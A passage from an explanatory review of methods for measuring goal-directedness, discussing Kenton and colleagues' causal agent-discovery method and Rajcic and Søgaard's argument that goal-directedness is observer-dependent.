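The procedure is known to mislabel a robot and a human as one agent when they share a goal. Kenton and colleagues suggest checking whether the decision rules assigned to a single agent form a cycle, which could be a sign that there are two agents.

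### How much depends on the observer

Which variables count as decisions or goals can change with the choice of variables, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of an engineer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer:

| Variables in the model | Labelled as the decision | Labelled as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
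| Thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement reflects how well a chosen model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They mainly criticise attempts to read goals from a network's internals and a measure by MacDermott and colleagues (2024) of how well a given goal predicts behaviour.

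One of their arguments is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or any food, and all three goals can predict the same behaviour. Kenton and colleagues' method partly addresses this because it doesn't rely only on the mouse's normal behaviour. An experimenter can replace the cheese with bread and see whether the mouse's rule changes. But this distinguishes only between goals that the experimenter thought to include and can vary independently, and there is always a finer distinction left to test.

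Rajcic and Søgaard also point to cycles. When two mice compete for the cheese, each has to reason about the other's rule, and the computation needed to solve such games grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but it doesn't make the answer depend on the observer, since a game can have a definite equilibrium that is infeasible to compute.

Their evidence against inferring goals from a network's internals is weaker. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and their predictions of each network's task from its weights were no better than chance. Interpretability researchers more often study activations within one network and test them by intervention, so the experiment provides little evidence about those methods.

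The choice of variables affects every causal graph, but experiments can still refute the predictions that follow from a graph's arrows. Once researchers have fixed the variables and the possible interventions, whether a decision rule adapts depends on the system. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. In a safety assessment, meeting these conditions would include checking whether a system labelled as having no goal keeps that label when the causal model also includes the system's training process.
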